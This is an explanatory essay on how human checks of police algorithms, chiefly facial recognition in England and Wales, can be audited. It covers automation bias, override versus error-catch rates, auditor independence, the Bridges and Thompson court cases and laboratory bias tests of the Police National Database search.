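# Who should audit police algorithms that people are said to oversee

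## What counts as a human check, an audit and an independent auditor

Police forces use software to suggest whom officers should stop, which victims need protection and where to send a patrol car. Face-matching systems compare a picture of someone's face with pictures the force already holds. Live facial recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist in real time. Retrospective facial recognition takes a stored image of an unknown person, such as one from a doorbell camera, and searches a database of known faces. Other systems produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to commit or suffer a crime, or how likely a crime is to happen in a particular place. Gunshot detection systems pick up loud bangs through microphones on rooftops and lamp posts, classify each bang as gunfire or something else, and locate it by comparing when the sound reached each microphone.

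All of these outputs are estimates, and some are wrong. A wrong one can lead police to handcuff an innocent person or leave a woman without protection from a violent partner. Forces and ministries usually respond to this worry by saying that a person checks the outputs. In *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a guide for the public, the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing, says the police "never rely solely on a machine" because a trained officer always looks at what the system found. A human check is a person's review of an output before police act on it. How much protection it gives depends on how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches, which the Home Office's assurance doesn't specify.

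### From an alert to a stop

In the Home Office's description of live facial recognition, officers first choose the place and time, draw up the watchlist and set the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports two faces as a possible match. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. The software then compares each passing face with the watchlist. If no comparison reaches the threshold, the system blurs the face and deletes the biometric data. If one does, officers nearby receive the camera still and the watchlist picture side by side. One of them decides whether the two pictures show the same person and whether to walk over. An officer who walks over talks to the person and sometimes makes an arrest.

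People intervene at several points, but the human check is the officer's comparison of the pictures. The threshold and the watchlist are set before there is any output to check. The conversation may clear up a mistake, but only after the police have stopped somebody. Because the officer reviews only alerts, the check can't catch the system's failure to flag a wanted man.

Retrospective facial recognition searches add a second reviewer. The system returns a list of the most similar faces, a trained operator decides whether any of them is a match, and an investigating officer makes further checks. A second reviewer helps, but the investigator already knows what the operator concluded. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A second reviewer is less exposed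 to the first one's bias when neither knows the other's answer.

A risk score is harder to check than a pair of photographs, because the event it forecasts has not happened yet. With gunshot detection, the reviewer may not be a police officer. In ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, the vendor's employees listen to the recording before the police get an alert.

### When a check is only nominal

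Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Both junior and experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which people overrode accurate outputs because they trusted themselves too much, and others in which operators found the machine's mistakes. This mixed evidence is a reason to test each human check rather than assume that it works or fails.

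A nominal check is a human check that exists on paper but catches few of the system's errors, because the reviewer lacks the information, time, skill, authority or motive to disagree. Sterz and colleagues derive similar conditions from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They say an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions (including her attention) and intentions that fit the role. The five tests are a more practical version of these conditions, and most of the EDPS's cases fail at least one of them.

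Information means something to check the output against. An officer with two photographs can compare the faces, but one who sees only the words "high risk" can only agree or guess. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they saw its outputs in a form that made accuracy hard to judge. Adding an explanation does not reliably fix this. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with limited but easily readable explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of the clinicians' choices.

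The Polish advisers were short of time as well, because their caseloads were too heavy. The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions rather than police forces, proposes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. Time matters more when the decision is urgent, such as when the person in the alert is walking away.

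Skill includes knowing both the subject and how the particular system goes wrong. Police officers in the Basque Country, and later judges, have used a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly had too little training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. The radiologists knew their subject and still made mistakes, so seniority doesn't replace knowledge of how a system fails. Research that the EDPS cites suggests that showing operators real failures during training reduces automation bias.

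An operator can have the authority to override a system on paper but not in practice. Some managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared questions from above. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options". An operator also needs more than authority over single outputs. If a camera has been flagging the wrong people all morning, she needs to be able to halt the whole deployment. The EDPS checklist includes this power, with protection against reprisals.

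Motive is the test that police forces are least likely to apply to themselves. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data with welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing them, and according to the EDPS they had the theoretical power and the understanding to override them, but their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also observes that operators hesitate to override a recommendation that might later prove right. That fear is probably stronger in policing, because an officer can blame the machine after acting on a false alert, but not after dismissing a true one and letting a wanted person go.

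EDPS staff also discuss the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers would also have agreed with the tool frequently if its scores were mostly right. Showing automation bias requires evidence of what officers did when the scores were wrong.

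Passing the five tests also doesn't prove that a check works. The tests explain why a check fails, but finding out whether it fails requires counting errors. Policymakers have mostly avoided doing so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green found that their policies reject rubber-stamping but offer no standard for recognising meaningful oversight.

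British law now relies on the same word, "meaningful". Under Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended with full effect from February 2026, a police decision counts as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision also has a serious adverse effect on someone, the force must normally tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A force can set these duties aside, for example to protect an investigation, but must then promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. A force that describes a nominal check as meaningful therefore avoids all of these duties.

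The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted criteria for the equivalent rule in general data protection law. The draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that reviewers should have the training to understand the system and the discretion to change the decision, and that they should review every case before the decision takes effect, not just make occasional spot checks. The draft does not cover police processing, although the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the police provisions as similar. For policing, the minister can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, in principle without any evidence of what reviewers do.

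### Override rate and error-catch rate

Forces can most easily produce the override rate, the share of all outputs that operators reject or change, but the figure that matters is the error-catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they reject or correct. The EDPS checklist lists both as example indicators of human oversight. One cannot replace the other, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a face-matching system produces 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are wrong. Two reviewers each look at all 1,000 and reject 50. All 50 of the first reviewer's rejections are wrong alerts. The second reviewer rejects at random, so about 10 of her 50 rejections are wrong alerts.

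| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts rejected | 50 | about 10 |
| Error-catch rate | 25% | about 5% |
| Correct alerts rejected | 0 | about 40 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 150 | about 190 |

Of the 950 alerts that the second reviewer accepts, about 190 are wrong. That is 20%, the same share as before she reviewed them. If the force instead rejected the same number of alerts at random, it would lose no accuracy and its published override rate would stay the same.

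An auditor who knows how often the system is wrong can learn something from the override rate. The error-catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the share of outputs that are wrong. Here that is 5% divided by 20%, or 25%, so the first reviewer is doing as well as anyone can who rejects only 50 alerts. But this is only a maximum, and a reviewer with the same override rate could catch no errors. The maximum also depends on how often the system is wrong. If only 10 alerts in 1,000 were wrong and a reviewer rejected exactly those, her override rate would be 1% and she would have caught every error. A high override rate doesn't show that a reviewer is checking well either. Somebody who rejected 500 of the original alerts at random would catch about half of the errors but also reject about 400 correct alerts. An auditor needs to know both how many errors a reviewer catches and how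 many correct outputs she rejects.

Measuring either requires knowing which outputs were wrong, but ordinary records provide only part of this information. Officers who accept an alert and stop someone usually find out who the person is, but if they reject the alert, nobody learns whether they were right. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, calls for a log of overrides with reasons. Such a log is necessary, but auditors cannot calculate an error-catch rate from it alone.

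The obvious remedy is to plant outputs for which the tester already knows the correct answer. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and records whether the screener notices. The EDPS recommends planting similar anomalies, as long as the exercise harms nobody. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

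Testing a reviewer with planted false matches takes more than a handful of them. If she rejects 5 of 20, the true share of errors she catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. If she rejects 50 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 19% to 31%. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, because crude fakes are easier to spot and would make her catch rate look too high.

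### Why an outsider has to test the people too

The operator cannot run these tests on herself. The next layer up is the force's internal review, in which supervisors, analysts and data protection staff look at many decisions together. The oversight body is an institution outside the force that examines how the force uses the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight that enforces the rules. The compliance officer in its medical example works in the hospital, whereas an oversight body for the police has to sit outside the force.

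Internal reviewers know the work, have the logs and can change a procedure the same day. But they answer to the people who bought the system and told the public that officers check it.

To estimate the harm to the public, an outside auditor needs to know both how many errors the system makes and how many of them the operator misses. In the invented example, a software test would find 200 wrong alerts in 1,000 whichever reviewer was on duty, but one reviewer lets 150 of them through and the other about 190. For this reason the EDPS wants external audits to cover how far operators depend on the output, whether they have the time and information to intervene, what training they get, and whether colleagues welcome disagreement. It also suggests asking whether operators should record their own judgement before they see the system's.

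Most of the employers whom the ICO questioned about recruitment for *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their software only supported human decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO looked at what managers did and concluded that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions. When there were many applications, managers tended to read the high-scoring ones properly and approve the rejection of low-scoring ones with little scrutiny, so the same person was carrying out real and nominal checks within a single batch. If police officers treat risk scores this way, they will neglect the low-scoring cases, where a wrong score may leave a victim without protection.

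### Audit, inspection, advice and authorisation

An audit is a systematic examination of a system and its use against stated criteria, with recorded evidence and findings. The criteria should be specific enough for a police force to fail, such as "reviewers reject at least 90% of planted false matches" rather than "officers exercise appropriate judgement". An organisation that works through the EDPS checklist by itself has done what the EDPS calls a self-assessment, and should not call it an audit. The ICO can audit an organisation by consent or compel an audit by issuing an assessment notice under section 146 of the Data Protection Act, as its template *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report* explains.

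Inspection is broader than an audit and relies more on professional judgement. Inspectors visit a police force, interview people, read files and report on how well the force does some part of its job. In England and Wales, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services does this work. Inspectors may look at an algorithm in passing without measuring its errors or how well people catch them.

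Ethics advice usually comes earlier, when a force brings a proposal to a committee for an opinion. The committee can ask whether the force should want the system at all, a question that an audit against fixed criteria may not cover. But it relies largely on what the force chooses to present, and the force may go ahead whatever the committee says. Prior authorisation also comes before use, but the force cannot start without approval. Its weakness is that operators have made few or no real decisions by then, so the authoriser has to either trust that the human check works or demand a trial.

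### Questions for an oversight body

An auditor is independent if the agency, the vendor and the responsible minister have no control over its appointment, removal, funding, access to evidence or what it publishes. An independent auditor can still be useless if it lacks expertise or can't change anything, so the list of questions covers those two points as well.

- Who appoints its members, and who can remove them? A commissioner whom the minister can dismiss at will has a reason to be tactful about the minister's favourite project. Long tenure has its own risk, that auditors grow close to the people they examine, which is why the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes term limits or rotation.
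- Who pays? An auditor whom the force or vendor hires directly will want to be hired again. A public budget removes that pressure, but a minister can still shrink the budget.
- What may it see? It needs the rejected outputs as well as the accepted ones, the threshold settings, the training records and the software, and permission to plant test items. If the vendor's contract keeps any of this secret, the auditor will have to rely on the vendor's word.
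- Does it have the expertise? Testing a human check takes statistics and psychology as well as law and knowledge of policing. William Webster, Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wants to know whether the resources and expertise of the government's planned oversight body will match its responsibilities, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*.
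- May it publish without permission? When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it and, the EDPS reports, met with non-disclosure agreements.
- What can it stop? Binding power is the legal power to compel a change or end a use, as opposed to recommending it. Ofqual also had an external advisory group, which had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

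A weak answer to one question can undo strong answers to the others. A body with secure tenure but no right to see the logs can only report what the force shows it. Formal guarantees may not suffice either. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that even the risk of political influence over a data protection authority's decisions is enough to compromise its independence. The powers can also conflict. A body that authorises a system and later audits it is partly auditing its own decision, and has the same sort of reason to be lenient as the force does.

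## Live facial recognition in London and South Wales, where officers confirm each match

In the late 2010s, South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested live facial recognition on the public, and both relied on officers to confirm a match before stopping anyone. Two academics sat in the Met's control rooms during six of its trials and recorded what happened after the alerts. Their records allow an estimate, within wide limits, of how many of the system's errors the officers caught.

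### From the watchlist to the street

The Court of Appeal judgment *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the Welsh trial worked. For each event the force drew up a new watchlist of 400 to 800 people, mostly from custody photographs. The list included suspects and people wanted on warrants, but also missing people and some who were "simply of possible interest". Cameras on vans and poles filmed everyone who came within range. The manufacturer usually suggests a match threshold, but most systems let the police change it.

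A police officer operating the system compared the two pictures in each alert and could ask colleagues nearby to intervene. On one day in December 2017, the system produced ten alerts in a Cardiff shopping street. Two were wrong, and officers intervened in one of those two.

### What the researchers saw in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six of the Met's ten trials, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The researchers watched the operators at work, attended briefings and debriefings, talked to officers on the street and read documents the force gave them. An outside research project paid for the study. The researchers needed the Met's permission to enter the van, but not its approval to publish. The Met saw a draft and declined its right of reply, then attacked the findings once they were public, according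 to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019).

The threshold was 0.55 on a scale from zero to one, as the manufacturer recommended. The system produced 46 alerts. Three came before the officers on the street were in place and one repeated an earlier alert, which leaves 42. Officers rejected 16 of these and tried to stop the other 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The system had matched eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly. The table splits the alerts at the point when an operator first rejected one, about halfway through the third trial.

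| Outcome | First seven alerts | Next 35 alerts | All 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected, identity never checked | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Accepted, person lost in the crowd | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stopped, wrong person | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Stopped, right person | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Highest possible error-catch rate | 0% | 67% | 53% |

The error-catch rate depends on how many of the 16 rejected alerts were wrong, which nobody knows because officers let those people walk on without identifying them. In the best case, all 16 were wrong and the four people lost in the crowd really were on the watchlist, so officers caught 16 of the system's 30 errors, or 53%. Three of the rejections are hard to dispute because the two pictures showed people of different sexes or ethnicities. In the worst case, only those three rejections were correct and the four lost people were also wrong matches, so officers caught three of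 21 errors, or 14%.

The override rate, 38%, would have looked healthy in a press release.

A few rejections were tested by accident. In the last Romford trial, officers on the street carried phones that showed them each alert at the same moment as the control room, together with possible matches that scored below the threshold. On at least five occasions, it was their decision that led to a stop, mostly while the control room was still deliberating. Two of the people stopped were on the watchlist and three were not. By Fussey and Murray's account, the control room rejected all three wrong matches but also one of the right ones, so one of the four tested rejections was a mistake. If the same proportion of the 16 untested rejections were mistakes, the error-catch rate across the six trials was between 40% and 46%. Four cases are far too few to rely on, but they do show that not every rejected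 alert can be counted as an error caught.

In a similar case in Soho, one operator decided that the people in the two pictures were too far apart in age to be the same person. His colleague had already left the van and stopped the person, who turned out to be the only confirmed match of the day.

### Why officers accepted so many wrong matches

The operators accepted the first seven alerts, and six of them were wrong. Commanders had told officers at every briefing that an alert alone never proved a match. But one officer told a briefing that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, and another called it very accurate. This overconfidence faded as the trials went on and operators started rejecting alerts.

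Officers also leaned towards stopping people. In Romford, if the operators in the van disagreed about a match, their policy was to intervene. Sometimes an operator radioed a description to officers on the street before deciding whether to accept the match, so that they wouldn't lose sight of the person. Each time, the officers attempted a stop, even when the operators later rejected the match. In Stratford, officers had a practical reason to hurry because they stood so close to the cameras that a flagged person would walk past them within seconds.

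One of the people the Romford street officers wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room rejected the match only after the stop.

Operators were told to accept a match if it was more likely than not to be correct. If they had judged this accurately, one would expect at least half of the people they stopped to be on the watchlist. Only eight of 22 (36%) were, although with so few stops, chance could explain some of the shortfall.

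A higher threshold might have spared more people from wrong stops than the officers' checks did. Fussey and Murray list the similarity score of every alert in Soho and Romford. A threshold of 0.61 would have cut the alerts there from 37 to seven, keeping six of the eight correct matches and removing all nine alerts that led to wrong stops. Picking the best threshold after seeing the results is easy, and the next trial might have gone differently. Still, an auditor who looked only at the operators would have missed the easiest way to reduce wrong stops.

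Comparing faces also doesn't catch errors in the watchlist. Two of the eight correct matches were to people whose watchlist entries were out of date. One of them was no longer wanted, and officers let the person go.

Choosing better operators might help. The Met had "super-recognisers", officers it judged unusually good at matching faces, but it used them on the street and not in the control room. The Forensic Science Regulator thought their work was "not based on scientifically validated methodology, nor are error rates known". Judging an operator's skill requires a record of how often the operator is right. The Met did not even officially record completion rates for its live facial recognition training, or refresh that training, according to a recent Information Commissioner's Office audit reported in Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial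 recognition*.

### False alerts are now rare

The accuracy figures from the trials are out of date. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) gives newer ones from the consultancy Leapwise Advisory, which analysed deployments by all forces in England and Wales. In 2024 there were 1,408 true alerts and 28 false ones. In 2025, up to 26 September, there were 1,898 true and 13 false, so about 0.7% of alerts were wrong. At the Notting Hill Carnival, 95 of 96 alerts were false in 2017, compared with two of 98 in 2025. Leapwise is hardly neutral, since it argues for expanding the technology and the Met's commissioner wrote the foreword to its report, but its choice of figures is unlikely to explain a change this large.

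The Met counted ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests after deployments over the same period. None of the arrests followed a false alert. In 2018 and early 2019, the Met's officers stopped 14 people by mistake in six trials. They now stop at most six in a year of much heavier use, which is a big improvement for the public.

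Whether the officers have improved is less clear. The system wrongly flagged ten people, and officers did not stop four of them. If operators rejected all four alerts, they caught 40% of the errors, but if they lost some of the four in the crowd, they caught fewer. With only ten errors, an observed rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. The fall in wrong stops could have come entirely from better software and settings.

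Rare errors also make the human check harder to do and to measure. An operator who accepted every alert in 2025 would have been right more than 99% of the time, which could teach operators to stop checking. The 13 false alerts across the whole country in nearly nine months are too few to distinguish an attentive force from a careless one, so someone would have to plant false matches to find out.

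Eight of the Met's ten false alerts concerned black people. Whether this points to a fault in the software depends partly on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If the share was 40% and every passer-by ran the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would concern black people only about 1% of the time. If it was 60%, this would happen about 17% of the time, and the result would mean very little. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, since a false alert requires a resemblance to somebody on it.

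### Why an officer's decision did not satisfy the equality duty

The Court of Appeal faced the same gap in the evidence in *Bridges*. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had challenged the South Wales trial. He said he had passed the cameras in the shopping street and outside a defence exhibition. He lost in the lower court but won on three of his five grounds on appeal in August 2020. He won the first, on privacy, because the force had no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. Its data protection impact assessment was defective for the same reason.

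The third concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*. Public authorities must consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, both before they adopt it and while they carry it out. Because the duty is about process, an authority can comply with it and still adopt a policy that affects some groups more than others. But it must make reasonable enquiries first, and it cannot delegate the duty.

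The lower court had been impressed by a "human failsafe", which required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to agree on a match before anyone intervened. The appeal judges gave this safeguard little weight. It couldn't show that the force had made the necessary enquiries at the start. People also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, which is why English judges must warn juries about identification evidence. Most importantly, Bridges was complaining that the force had never found out whether its software was biased, and having an officer review alerts one at a time doesn't address that complaint.

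One of the force's constables had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He found that 98% of the people correctly matched and 98.5% of those wrongly matched were "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias. But he didn't know the backgrounds of the people who had walked past without triggering an alert. About three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who weren't white north European. If such people made up 1.5% of the crowd, they were no more likely than anyone else to trigger a false alert, but if they made up only 0.5%, they were about three times as likely.

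The force's barrister replied that nobody could have this information, because the system deleted the data of unmatched people to protect their privacy. The judges accepted that, but said the software might still have a built-in bias and somebody needed to test for it. A force can test for bias without keeping records of passers-by, for instance by using volunteers. Fussey and Murray mention that Berlin's trial used a watchlist of volunteers.

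The other defence relied on a manager at the software vendor, who stated that its training images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not disclose the exact make-up of the images because it was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that without those details nobody could tell whether the software was biased. The judges declined to decide which of them was right about the technology. They held that the vendor's secrecy might be understandable but did not enable the force to discharge its own duty. South Wales Police had never checked, "either directly or by way of independent verification", whether its system was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept the trial status of the system as an excuse, since they thought a trial was, if anything, the time to collect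 the information.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see *Bridges* as a dispute over whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm for discrimination. After the case, the police must test first, which makes sense because a passer-by has neither the software nor the logs.

The ruling requires less than campaigners might have liked. The judges did not find that the software was biased. They declared that the force had broken the law but did not order it to stop using the cameras. Their words "either directly or" let a force do its own testing, so they did not require an outside auditor. They also did not order the vendor to open its training data, although a force that can't test the software without that data will have to find another supplier or another method. They accepted that officers make mistakes but did not require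 the force to measure how often.

### An audit without access

In 2022 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research group at the University of Cambridge, published an audit that people outside the police can carry out. In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit (2022) turned legal and ethical standards into questions about privacy, discrimination, accountability and oversight. She applied these questions to the South Wales trial in *Bridges*, the Met's ten trials and a three-month trial in which South Wales officers used a phone app to search for faces. All three failed to meet her minimum standards.

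One of her reasons was that none of the three ensured a reliable "human in the loop". The Met had published no evaluation of racial or gender bias before its live trials, and no demographic data on the arrests that followed. The ethics body overseeing the South Wales trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection, as far as she could tell from the available minutes.

This kind of audit is independent of the police and cheap to repeat. It works well for checking whether a force has published a bias test. It can't establish what share of the system's errors officers catch, because that requires access to the alerts, and its results are only as complete as what the force has released. Radiya-Dixit herself warns that a good score would not justify using the technology.

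The audit also explains how to read police accuracy claims. It gives the example of a system that scans 10,000 people and produces ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate is 0.07% of everyone scanned, but only 30% of the matches are correct, and the matches are what the operator has to check. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or about one in 250,000. The British Transport Police had an even lower rate in a 2026 trial at London railway stations, with one false alert from more than 500,000 faces. But that was the only alert in six months, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, so every alert was wrong. The Met's current alerts are accurate by either measure, but the rate it announced doesn't show what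 share of its alerts are correct.

Neither measure covers the wanted people the system fails to flag. To count these misses, a force has to add people it knows to the watchlist and have them walk past the cameras.

### Shaun Thompson and the limits of a court case

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, with a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that the stop lasted about 30 minutes and that Thompson was the victim of the crime for which the police wanted his brother.

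Brothers are hard to tell apart in photographs, so the operator's mistake is understandable. The officers' response on the street is more worrying. Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* that his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince them that the technology was wrong. Ball reports that photos of the passport on his phone did eventually satisfy them. On either account, the officers were slow to give up on the match even though they had better evidence than two pictures.

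Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. They challenged the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, after the stop, rather than the stop itself. They argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The policy allowed deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security at places such as major events, or where intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be present. It also set rules for watchlists and required senior officers to authorise deployments and assess each one's effect on people's rights. These constraints were enough to distinguish it from the policy in *Bridges*.

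The judges decided whether the rules are clear enough, but settled very little about how well officers check matches. They said that the merits of the technology were not their concern, and refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because these did not help answer the legal question. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached the equality duty, and the judges considered discrimination only "faintly asserted", as Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reports. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, likewise finds that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. A court in a case like this decides the points that the parties raise, and nobody raised the handling of false alerts, but an auditor could have asked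 for the Met's false alerts and what operators did with each one.

The lawsuit did get some results. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* says that the Met reviewed its policy after the legal action began and no longer lets officers put victims or associates of wanted people on a watchlist under broad categories. The Met also paid Thompson a settlement. He has said he will appeal. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports that the government has announced a law on police facial recognition and a watchdog that could stop a force from using it.

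## The Police National Database and what outside testers and inspectors found

Police search stored pictures far more often than they put live cameras on the street. The Police National Database, which British forces use to share intelligence, has had face search since 2013. Forces now run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an outside test of the software. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that some of these searches concern minor matters such as mail theft.

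Three outside organisations have examined the searches. A laboratory tested the software, the police inspectorate looked at what officers do with the results, and the ICO audited how forces handle the data. None has published how many of the software's wrong suggestions officers reject.

### How a search works and why it produces only a lead

An operator uploads the unknown person's picture. From the custody photographs that score at or above the match threshold, the software returns those that most resemble it, up to a maximum number. If the operator thinks one of them shows the same person, the investigator must also look at it and then find other grounds for suspicion before acting.

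The Home Office calls the result intelligence rather than evidence. One reason for caution is that the person in the picture may have no custody photograph. Without a similarity threshold, the software will still list the strangers who look most like the suspect. A threshold removes many of them, but the operator still has to tell any who remain from the suspect, whom they resemble, sometimes using a blurred picture. Useful corroboration therefore comes from something other than the face, such as a fingerprint, phone records or proof of where the candidate was that day.

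### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software used to search faces in the national database. The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, when police had been using this version of the search for about two years. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, took pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets and searched for them among roughly 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody photographs. The custody photographs were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, black and white people.

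In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three of these searches. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer had no photograph in the database, so every candidate the software returned was wrong. The table gives the results at five thresholds. Its last five columns show how often the software returned at least one candidate in this second set of searches.

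| Match threshold | Right person returned | Wrong candidate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

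The false match rate also varied by age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found a smaller share of the black volunteers (87%) than of the white (91%) or Asian (98%) volunteers.

The Home Office and the police have refused to say which threshold they use, but the Home Office did say that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the problem, that some groups are more likely to appear wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", because those circumstances include the setting that police use.

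Newspapers have reported that the software wrongly matches black women almost 100 times as often as white women. This is true at a threshold of 0.80, where the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%. The gap is clearly large, but the ratio is imprecise because the laboratory ran roughly 800 of these searches with pictures of white women, so 0.1% is about one false match. The ratio also depends on the threshold. At 0.70 it falls to about five, although the software wrongly matches far more women in both groups.

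A false match puts a stranger in the database at risk, and that stranger usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if the pictures searched followed the pattern of police arrests. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the wrong people. These estimates assume an evenly balanced database, which the real one is unlikely to be. The laboratory also warned that the choice of pictures to search can affect the balance between groups more than the software's own bias does.

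Real searches are probably less accurate than those in the test. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so more of the wrong people can score above any given threshold. The Home Office relies on trained operators and investigators to stop the bias from affecting investigations, but the laboratory excluded their work from the test.

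Even good operators may not remove the bias. If they rejected 90% of the false matches regardless of who was pictured, the share of these searches ending in a wrong match at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. The ratio between the groups would stay the same. To equalize the rates, operators would have to catch a larger share of the errors involving black women than of those involving white women.

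### The threshold goes up and comes back down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey describe the response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy between forces. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change.

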